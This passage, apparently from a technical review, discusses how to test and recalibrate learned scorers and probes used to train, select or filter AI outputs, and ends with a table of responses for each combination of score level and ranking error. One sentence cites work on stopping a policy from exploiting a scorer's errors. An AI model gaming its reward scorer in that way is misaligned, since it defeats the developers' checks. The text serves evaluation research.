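Ma and Zhao found the opposite in simulations. Labelling only the candidates that the model rated highest took 1,800 labels to earn a licence, while labelling random ones took 600, because the model could settle on a region that only looked good and never learn about the best one. Lin and colleagues, however, wanted to stop a policy from exploiting errors, whereas Ma and Zhao wanted to certify selection from a fixed population. For retraining, a mixture of high-scoring and random outputs seems sensible, though neither study tests one. For testing,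 the developer still needs a sample in which every output had a known chance of selection.

A developer should not use a scorer that ranks outputs incorrectly to train a policy, pick answers or filter outputs. If its scores are still right on average, that average can describe the tested policy. If the average is wrong too, the scorer has no safe use until a retrained version passes the test. Until then, the developer would have to rely on answer keys, human review or an independent scorer that has passed its own test.

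| Level | Order | Response | Evidence for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Continue until the policy, the scorer or the traffic changes | Ma and Zhao's licences held in design tasks; untested for language-model scorers |
| Wrong | Right | Recalibrate on the current policy's outputs and reset thresholds | Shire and Kim restored probes' false-alarm rates by resetting thresholds |
| Right | Wrong | Retrain on labelled current outputs, and until then use the score only for this policy's average | Lin and colleagues kept a judge's ranking above chance with new results; limiting the score to averages is an inference |
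| Wrong | Wrong | Stop relying on the score until a retrained scorer passes both tests | An inference from the other results; no direct test |
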